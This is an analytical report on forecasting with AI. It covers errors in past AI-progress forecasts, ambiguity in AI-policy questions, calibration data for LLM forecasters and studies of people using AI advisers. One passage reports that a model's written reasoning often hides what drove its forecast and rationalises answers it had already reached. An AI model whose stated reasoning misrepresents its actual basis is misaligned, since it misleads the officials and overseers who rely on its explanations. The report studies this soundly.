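The errors go in both directions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, which described very fast progress leading to superintelligent AI. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which "the one exception" was Cybench, a cybersecurity test on which forecasters' predictions were 20 points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment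 by now.

The length of task that AI can complete in practice is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares trend forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research work. Extending METR's benchmark trend gave task lengths, at an 80% success rate, that were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* forecasts were more than 110 times both figures. Forecasts that were too low for benchmark tasks can therefore be too high for ordinary work, which is messier.

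Forecasters have revised their estimates sharply in response to recent events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

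Markets moved even further. After the Riemann proof, the price of a contract on whether someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium Problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. He also thought the prices for later years were too low to make sense. An official who checked this market twice, a week apart, would have seen two very different forecasts of AI progress, and neither can be scored yet.

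### AI policy: few scored questions

Forecasts that are right about technical trends can still be wrong about politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The 2021 forecast correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and the size of training runs in 2024. Its errors were mostly political and cultural. It predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological networks, and AI that changed people's political views. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

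Nardo chose the examples and the forecasts had no probabilities attached, so this is not a scored record. But the mistaken political forecasts overestimated upheaval, while the mistaken benchmark forecasts underestimated progress. Raising every AI forecast in response to Todd's table would make the political ones worse.

Few scored questions are about AI policy. One is the Metaculus question about Anthropic's status as a supply chain risk. Detecting a 5-point lead by either people or bots takes about 100 questions. Even with six AI-policy questions in every round and three rounds a year, collecting that many would take between five and six years. Lawmaking is also slow. A question about whether a bill will pass this year provides one outcome after twelve months, and a delay to a regulation may only become official shortly before the original deadline.

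The blog Astral Codex Ten's 2026 prediction contest, hosted on Metaculus, includes a question on whether the US will adopt an "AI safety federal statute or executive order" during 2026. Metaculus publishes detailed criteria with every question, but some entrants worked only from the titles. One, who asked whether the criteria existed anywhere, put the chance of an AI-made song reaching the top 20, the subject of another question, at anywhere from 5% to 80% depending on what counted as AI-made.

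The title of the policy question leaves room for a similar spread. The table applies two plausible readings to some hypothetical events.

| Hypothetical event | Any federal measure about AI risks counts | Only binding safety duties on AI developers count |
|---|---|---|
| An executive order creates a task force to study AI risks | Yes | No |
| An executive order tells agencies to buy only models that have passed safety tests | Yes | No, since it binds agencies |
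| The annual defence act includes a clause on testing military AI | Yes | Probably not |
| A statute makes developers report dangerous incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Congress passes that statute in December and the president signs it in January 2027 | No | No |

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of "yes" on the broad reading and 5% on the narrow one. If the narrow reading applies and no measure with binding duties appears, answering 70% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and answering 5% gets 0.0025, even though both answers come from the same beliefs about Washington. A system that reads only the headline can worsen its score on this question by more than the average difference between a superforecaster and a member of the public over many questions.

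The word "or" matters as much as "safety" because an executive order needs only the president's signature, while a statute also needs a majority in both houses of Congress. If a qualifying order has a 40% chance and a statute has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 43%. A company that read 43% as the risk of new legislation would overestimate that risk almost ninefold. The next president can also revoke an order but not a statute, so the two outcomes call for different preparations.

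A forecast should usually fall as the deadline approaches, even when nothing happens. If the chance in January is 30% and the measure is equally likely to come at any time, the chance should fall to about 16% by July and 3% by the start of December. One reader complained that forecasting many of the previous year's questions involved little more than lowering the probability in this way. For laws, the decline should be slower, because Congress often finishes major bills at the end of the year. The annual defence act, for instance, usually becomes law in December. A bot that assumes a law is equally likely to pass at any time would be too confident of "no" in late autumn, when a policy team most needs the forecast.

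A "yes" would not settle who is affected either. A reader wondered whether a US measure would apply to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. The question in the title doesn't cover this, so a British regulator couldn't learn the answer from even a perfect forecast.

Unprecedented agreements are even harder to forecast. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He suspected that the systems had not proved themselves on any question like this one, and noted that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But the experts' record concerns technical progress, and Nardo's examples suggest that it is a poor guide to treaties. If there is no treaty, the outcome will barely distinguish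 the two systems' forecasts, because their Brier scores will differ by less than 0.0004.

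## Are model forecasts calibrated, and does the written reasoning help to tell?

An official who receives a 90% forecast can't tell from the number whether the system's 90% forecasts come true nine times out of ten. The official can check this against the system's past forecasts if enough of them have resolved, but the system's written reasons are a much weaker guide.

### Sorting forecasts into bands

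Suppose a system gave a 90% probability to each of 20 events, and 14 happened. If its forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect about 18 to happen, and 14 or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But 20 events are too few to tell how large the error is, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced almost exactly this result in Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). Nel gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all due to resolve after 1 October 2025. The models saw only each question and its resolution criteria. The table sorts Claude's forecasts into ten bands.

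| Forecast band | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% | 14.0 |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15.1% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 20–30% | 42 | 24.8% | 33.3% | 8.5 |
| 30–40% | 31 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 0.4 |
| 40–50% | 36 | 43.9% | 33.3% | 10.6 |
| 50–60% | 34 | 56.6% | 35.3% | 21.3 |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64.1% | 72.4% | 8.3 |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75.1% | 54.2% | 20.9 |
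| 80–90% | 16 | 85.4% | 68.8% | 16.6 |
| 90–100% | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% | 24.6 |

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) defines as the average gap across the bands, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. Claude's error is 12 points, or 0.120. Events it gave the lowest probabilities happened more often than forecast, and events it gave the highest probabilities happened less often, which is the pattern of an overconfident forecaster.

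With so few forecasts in each band, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average error of about 0.06 by chance. Claude's error is about twice that.

Calibration is only one part of the Brier score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes a standard way to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always answering with the overall rate, which was about 40% here. Calibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each band and that band's actual rate. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each band's rate and the overall rate. Claude's score is uncertainty plus calibration minus discrimination, or 0.241 + 0.020 − 0.034 = 0.227. Perfect recalibration would improve it by only about 0.02. Claude falls short of a good forecaster mainly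 because its discrimination is weak, and adjusting its probabilities can't fix that.

### Overconfident or too cautious

Nel reports much larger calibration errors for the other four models, from 0.284 to 0.395, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. That conclusion probably rests on the models misinterpreting the prompt, which asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If these were probabilities of "yes", it predicted "yes" almost every time and should have been right about 40% of the time. But its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in "no".

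Another figure in the same paper mostly avoids this problem. When the models were more than 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, depending on the model. Well-calibrated models would have been wrong less than 10% of the time, so these models were overconfident, but by less than the headline errors suggest.

Other tests gave the models more to work with, and most found smaller errors.

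| Forecaster | What it received | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Question only | 0.120 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Question and news articles | 0.255 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Question and news articles | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Question, news and market price | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 | Question, news and market price | 0.042 |
| Market price | – | 0.069 |

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the figures for GLM-4.5-Air and Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The paper tested small open models on questions that require a short answer, such as a name, rather than "yes" or "no". Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers trained specifically for forecasting, was nearly calibrated when it gave probabilities below 50% and overconfident above that. Answers it gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and answers it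 gave 75% were right only 44% of the time.

The lower calibration errors come from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a live test of 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest error, and its forecasts below 10% or above 90% were almost always right. The weaker models had errors of up to about 0.2. However, the models could rely on the market price, and 76% of the events were sports.

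Alur and colleagues, who built the AIA Forecaster, found that their models had the opposite fault and hedged too much. The models gave 60% when the evidence supported 85%, or 95% to events that were already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen.

Access to news may explain much of this disagreement. In a live test on 64 markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. A score far above 0.25 requires forecasts that are both confident and often wrong, so the system was badly overconfident without news, even though it hedged when it had news. *ForecastGym* fits this pattern. Without evidence, its four models did worse than a constant 50%, but with evidence their average was as well calibrated as the market. An agency should therefore not assume that a scaffolded system's calibration record also applies to the underlying model on its own.

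### Averaging and recalibration

Averaging several runs removes some of the random error. On ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues reduced the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 for the mean of ten. The median scored about the same (0.1138). But averaging moves forecasts towards 50% when the runs disagree, so the result may need adjusting towards 0% or 100%.

The AIA Forecaster adjusts its probabilities with a form of Platt scaling, which raises the odds to a power. Alur and colleagues took the power, √3 (about 1.73), from earlier research.

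| Forecast before correction | Forecast after correction |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 98% |

The correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging gave. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to a different set of past questions, the score was 0.1104, so a little over half of the gain remained. Isotonic regression, which fits a free-form curve, did worse in the same test (0.1134) because it more easily fits quirks in the questions it is trained on.

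The superforecasters' median forecasts on these questions were hedged too, with a best power of 1.72, almost the same as the value Alur and colleagues used. The best power for their own system was 2.27, but that figure comes from a backtest, where any leaked outcomes would make bolder forecasts look better than they are.

The right correction depends on the system. Murphy found no clear gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an early test on another model, Kimi K2.5, recalibration improved the Brier Index by 0.7 points when the model saw the market price and 1.5 when it did not. Pushing forecasts further from 50% makes an overconfident forecaster less accurate. In Nel's test, raising the odds to the power √3 would move Claude's average forecast in its top band from 94.6% to 99.3% and worsen the Brier score there from about 0.27 to 0.30. Only 70% of the events in that band happened, and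 matching that rate would require a power of about 0.3, which pulls forecasts towards 50%. An agency that switches to a new model therefore needs to check the correction again.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of one model with five different scoring rules as the reward. Training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error, while training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and discrimination.

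Sarfati and colleagues instead trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044 and ranked answers about as well as the stated probabilities did. Outsiders need access to the model's internals to build such a probe, and most commercial suppliers do not allow this.

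### Why rare events are hardest to check

The forecasts that matter most to a government are often in the lowest probability range, where the evidence is thinnest. If a system gives a 2% chance to each of 200 possible coups whose true chance is 5%, about ten will happen instead of the four its forecasts imply.

A checker who rejects the 2% claim when eight or more coups happen would wrongly reject an accurate 2% forecaster about 5% of the time and catch the mistaken one about 79% of the time. With only 50 questions, keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% would require a threshold of four coups, which would catch the mistaken forecaster only 24% of the time.

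Collecting 200 questions of the same kind is difficult. Asking about forty countries once a year for five years would produce enough, but few systems stay unchanged that long. The outcomes may also not be independent, since one regional war could set off several coups. Pooling countries also assumes that the system makes the same error everywhere, but it might overestimate the risk in unstable countries and underestimate it in calm ones.

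The Brier score barely penalizes underestimating the probability of rare events. Forecasting 2% when the true probability is 5% worsens the score by an average of 0.03² = 0.0009 per question, which would barely move a system on a leaderboard. But across 200 such forecasts, a ministry relying on them would plan for four coups and face ten on average.

Adjustments that improve average scores can make forecasts of unlikely events worse. The √3 correction turns a 5% forecast into 0.6%. If 5% was right, the expected score worsens by about 0.002 per question, which gains elsewhere can easily hide. Murphy's system has the opposite problem, because it never submits a forecast below 2% or above 98%. This protects it from disastrous scores, but it also gives an event with a one-in-1,000 chance the same 2% as an event with a one-in-50 chance.

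### Do the probabilities fit together?

Evaluators can run logical checks on forecasts of rare events without waiting for outcomes. The simplest is to ask the model separately for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't. The two should sum to 100%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a mismatch by the profit it offers a trader. The trader replaces the two forecasts with a consistent pair and earns the same amount whichever way the event turns out, under a logarithmic scoring rule. If the forecaster gives *f* to the event and *g* to its negation, the profit is

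−2 ln[√(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*)].

The profit is zero when *f* and *g* sum to 1. If a model gives 60% to each party in a two-party election, the profit is 0.041. The same error yields a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 40% for its negation sum to 90% and yield a profit of 0.010. Forecasts of 1% for a coup and 89% for "no coup" also sum to 90% but yield 0.057. This is sensible, because 89% for "no coup" implies an 11% chance of a coup, which is 11 times the model's direct forecast.

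Yang and colleagues ran related checks on 100 of their events, including some where only one of several outcomes could happen and some where one outcome included another. They report that most models handled these cases correctly and gave stable answers when the wording of the prompt changed. This improves on FiveThirtyNine, a 2024 bot that failed simple checks of this kind.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes. Failing is more informative because at least one of the two numbers must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

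### Does the explanation reveal the error?

The largest study of how written explanations relate to forecast accuracy covers human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project, each attached to a forecast whose outcome was known. It measured accuracy relative to the recent crowd forecast, so that easy questions did not distort the comparison. Longer explanations did not come with more accurate forecasts (the correlation was below 0.01).

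Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations without seeing the probabilities. Their ratings correlated only 0.07 with accuracy but 0.62 with length. The raters also gave almost no weight to signs of extreme confidence, which were the strongest warning of a poor forecast. In a second dataset, where readers rated how much an explanation helped them update their own forecasts, the correlation with accuracy was higher, at 0.19.

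Karvetski and colleagues then had a language model score each explanation for 60 patterns, such as the use of statistics or reliance on gut feeling. A combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.23 on the explanations that people had rated. Accuracy rose steeply within the lowest-scoring third of explanations and barely changed above it, so an analyst could use the score to discard weak forecasts but not to choose among the rest. Over a whole season, the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy was their accuracy in the previous year (0.70, against 0.55 for the text score).

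These patterns may be less informative about language models. A person who mentions base rates has usually looked them up, but a model may mention them because its prompt requires it.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as forecasting agents on up to 120 past questions, using only articles from before a simulated date. Software then compared the sources and events the models cited with a timeline of what had led to each outcome, built after the question resolved. When the models could search, 63.7% of the sources behind correct forecasts also appeared in the later evidence, compared with 61.5% for incorrect ones, so this measure of sourcing barely helped to tell which forecasts were correct.

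The gap was wider (62.6% against 48.0%) when the agents also had to draw a graph of causes and effects. Drawing the graph made the reasoning easier to inspect but reduced overall accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. The timelines are an imperfect standard, since human reviewers accepted only 68% of the events they checked.

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning describes what produced its forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and measured how far the forecast and the reasoning changed, allowing for ordinary variation between runs. Removing the article moved the forecast by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning showed no change, so a reader could not have learned from it that the article mattered.

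The model was more open about fabricated evidence. When the researchers inserted one misleading article, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without mention on only 2.5%. A reader could have seen where the false claim came from, but the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

In a third experiment, a larger version of the model answered immediately, with no reasoning. Its confidence correlated strongly with its confidence after full reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and on 67% of questions it gave the answer it most often reached with reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. These are small open models, and larger ones may gain more from reasoning, as Metaculus's own bots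 did in spring 2026. But in this experiment, the model mostly wrote justifications for forecasts it would have made anyway.

Most arguments don't imply a specific probability, so a fluent one can accompany almost any number. For example, "Talks resumed last week, but the last three rounds collapsed" fits a 15% chance of a ceasefire as well as a 40% chance. "Three of the last 20 such talks produced a ceasefire" points to about 15%, and a reader can check the count.

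Reading a model's explanation can reveal factual mistakes, such as the models' misreading of the Panama Canal's transit limits in *ForecastGym*, but it cannot show whether a system's 15% forecasts come true 15% of the time. It also may not reveal when a model remembers the outcome from training.

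## Experiments on people who consult model forecasts

An official who reads a model's forecast will usually combine it with their own judgment, so the accuracy of their final view is what matters in practice. Researchers have studied this by giving people an AI adviser and scoring their answers. Most experiments used models that are now several generations old, and some used no real model.

### A good assistant and a bad one

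In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a US index of transport shares, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the Bitcoin network (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

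The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth, in units of the spread of the control group's errors. Lower is better.

| | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group's median forecast, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

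Across all six questions, the good assistant cut the average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that was not significant. The bad assistant's surprising success comes from the Bitcoin question. Many people seem to have confused the Bitcoin network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin and answered far too low. The bad assistant's users gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher, which was closer to the truth.

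Without that question, the good assistant cut the error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024). Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Both assistants beat the control with or without the question.

Much of that gain may come from learning the rough size of an unfamiliar quantity, such as the Dow Jones Transportation Average. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the good one was 6% too low and the bad one 13% too high, and either answer would help someone who did not know the index's rough level. An official judging whether a ceasefire will hold has no such number to look up, and so may gain less from an assistant.

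The experiment also can't show whether the bad assistant made people overconfident, because participants gave a single number for each question and no probability. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether people do better with an assistant than without one, because the control group had a chatbot too.

The last row of the table matters most to an agency that pools its analysts' forecasts. The bad assistant helped the average person but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. A likely reason is that people who consult the same bad source share its mistakes, so pooling can't cancel them. The result depends on dropping the Bitcoin question, so it is only a tentative warning.

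### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

Researchers were pairing forecasters with machines before modern chatbots existed. After the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, IARPA funded a contest to combine human judgment with machines that can process more data than analysts can. According to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page, the aim was accurate forecasting that could cover many questions. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, describe a first trial in which volunteers, paid online workers and an automated statistical model forecast more than 150 questions.

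One of the systems, SAGE, ran for eight months with 1,085 users and 398 forecasting problems. Its machine forecasts came from statistical methods that project a series, such as an oil price, from its past values. According to *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (2023), the combined system was more accurate than a human-only baseline, and skilled users benefited from seeing the machine forecasts.

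This is encouraging evidence from a long test on geopolitical questions, but the models were much weaker than today's. People could add information from the news, which those statistical models couldn't read, whereas a current LLM forecaster reads more news than its user does.

### Editing a stronger model's answer

When a model is more accurate than its user, the user can make the model's answers worse by changing them. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from roughly 56% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

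Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a similar pattern on difficult exam questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model. People kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so the results apply to people who know less than the model, and an experienced diplomat might do better.

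The closest test on real forecasts is a small pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast live Polymarket questions on economics, business and international relations that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some worked without AI, and others used one of four models, from the small open model Llama 3.1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked.

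| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model came close to the market price. The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made did worse than someone who answers 50% every time. Ming thinks they used the model to confirm their first idea rather than to challenge it. The 42 AI users had an average score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone.

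These results are too fragile to guide policy. Ming calls the comparison between styles descriptive, because people chose their own style and those who reasoned with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Each person answered only ten questions, the same ten as the other two people on their team. Ming also excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible and points to a data error. A larger replication, with its analysis fixed in advance, is in preparation.

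### Do superforecasters plus AI beat either alone?

Good Judgment has argued that "the answer is Superforecasters plus AI" because, it says, machines rely on the past when data are sparse and people resist overreacting to the news. "Plus" could mean averaging the two forecasts, or having superforecasters read the AI's forecast before making their own.

For averaging, the formula for blending a model with a market price applies here too. With equal weights on two forecasts *f* and *g*, the Brier score of the blend simplifies to

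(average of their two scores) − (*f* − *g*)² / 4.

Suppose a superforecaster gives 70%, an AI system gives 50%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The blended forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is better than that average by 0.2² / 4 = 0.01. The gain is the same if the event doesn't happen.

If superforecasters and an AI system are equally accurate overall, as ForecastBench now suggests, a simple average of their forecasts must beat both unless they always agree. The gain is small, however. If their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by 0.0025. A plain average does worse than the better forecaster alone if their scores differ by more than half the average squared disagreement between their forecasts, or 0.005 in this example. Giving the better forecaster more weight would help, but choosing the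 weight requires a record of both on the same questions.

Good Judgment has not published such a comparison. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment says that before the September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters held at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve then cut rates. This is only one decision, and it doesn't support combining superforecasters' forecasts with an AI's, because blending in the AI's lower forecast would have worsened the superforecasters' score.

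The Metaculus contests come closer to testing the second meaning. The Pros, who use AI tools, did about as well as the bots in 2026. If people with AI had a large advantage over AI alone on short-term questions, it would probably have appeared there. But the Pros chose their own tools, and no comparable team worked without AI, so the contests can't show how much the tools helped.

In Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the person answers before seeing the model's answer. One person and the model each answer "yes" or "no", and a second person decides if they disagree. If people are right with probability *h*, the model with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right with probability

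*h*² + 2*ah*(1 − *h*).

When people are 70% accurate and the model is 75% accurate, the procedure reaches 80.5% accuracy, better than either alone. When the model is 90% accurate, the procedure reaches only 86.8%, because the people overrule the model too often. The gain also shrinks when people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. It beat a majority vote of three people by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

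However, yes-or-no answers hide the difference between a 5% and a 20% chance of a coup, since everyone should answer "no" to both.

Another approach is to train or instruct the model to make different mistakes from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests prompts that tell GPT-5 to guess whether people's forecasts will be too high or too low and to adjust in the opposite direction. The test uses 181 ForecastBench questions that experts had already answered. GPT-5 came out about a year after the 2024 human round, so its training data may include information about the outcomes.

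### Several models, one opinion

An official who consults several companies' models may not get independent advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of human forecasters in earlier research and concludes that the three models behave almost like one.

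The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When a surprising event happens, all sensible forecasts are too low, even if they were made independently. The models also all tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, and asking a second model would not have corrected that.

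Spiro then looked for signs that models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than its general movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used models from 2024 to stand in for the earlier ones that forecasters had in early 2023. It is therefore weak evidence that forecasters were not copying models then, and no evidence about 2026.

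### When people follow the machine

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation attributed to either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers used no real AI and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

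When the advice came from the supposed AI, people with almost no background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The share was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. The 16% figure is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

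Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, because some of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, since they had got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, against 50% for guessing. Telling people that the AI had undergone extensive testing, rather than that testing was still under way, raised switching by only about two percentage points. That label was the closest the experiment came to showing people a track record, and it contained no numbers.

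### Long explanations, hedged wording and displayed probabilities

A longer answer from a model can be more persuasive without being more accurate. In their main test of explanations, Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with long, short or no explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with none least. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

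The models' internal probabilities were much more informative, at about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6, so the explanations didn't convey most of the information in those probabilities about the models' reliability.

Wording helped to close this gap. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and more confident in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. But their own answers didn't improve. They could see that the model was unsure but knew too little to find a better answer. Similarly, an official who learns that a forecast is unreliable will benefit only if they have another source to consult.

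Seeing an AI's probabilities can also change how people use probabilities themselves. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were given an AI's probabilities and judged whether images showed blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. At first, people's own probabilities were far too extreme. In the group that saw the AI's original, miscalibrated probabilities, a stated 90% corresponded to a true chance of about 65% at the start and 77% by the third phase. These figures come from the experiment's model of people's judgments and ignore any general lean towards "yes" or "no".

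A badly calibrated system can therefore improve the calibration of users who started out worse, but this doesn't make its own forecasts safe to use. The group was also still far from accurate, and judging cell images is a very different task from forecasting a war.

### What people gain by forecasting themselves

People benefit from making their own forecasts, even if a model's forecast is better. Harford compares asking for a forecast with asking a chatbot to write an essay, where the user gets the text but misses the thinking involved in writing it. In a scenario exercise, experts and decision-makers have to work through possible futures together, and that discussion can be more useful than the scenarios.

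Tetlock, Mellers and the psychologist Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford explains this by arguing that good forecasts require an open mind. Someone who has to estimate the probability that a rival party's policy will succeed, and will later be scored on that estimate, has a reason to look for evidence against their own view.

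The finding applies to people who make forecasts and receive scores. An official who only reads a model's forecast would miss the benefit, but so would one who makes vague predictions that nobody checks. The finding also doesn't show that people who already forecast would become more polarised if they stopped.

Ming tested a possible compromise, a small model re-tuned to ask questions and withhold answers. In a separate group of 30 people, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of people using ordinary models. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149 (lower is better), about the same as people with no AI, while those who could copy scored 0.104. Users rated the model 1 or 2 out of 10. Practice in forecasting may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat in the short term, and people may avoid tools that require it.

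Ming also recorded brain activity in seven volunteers and found that those who mostly copied the model showed 43% less of a signal that some researchers associate with mental effort. The sample is tiny, and researchers dispute whether the signal measures effort.

### From volunteers to governments

None of these experiments tested serving officials. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the public by arguing that senior officials have not had decades of experience with AI that would lead them to think differently, and that fairly junior staff would identify aircraft in practice.

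Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) checked this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
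| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

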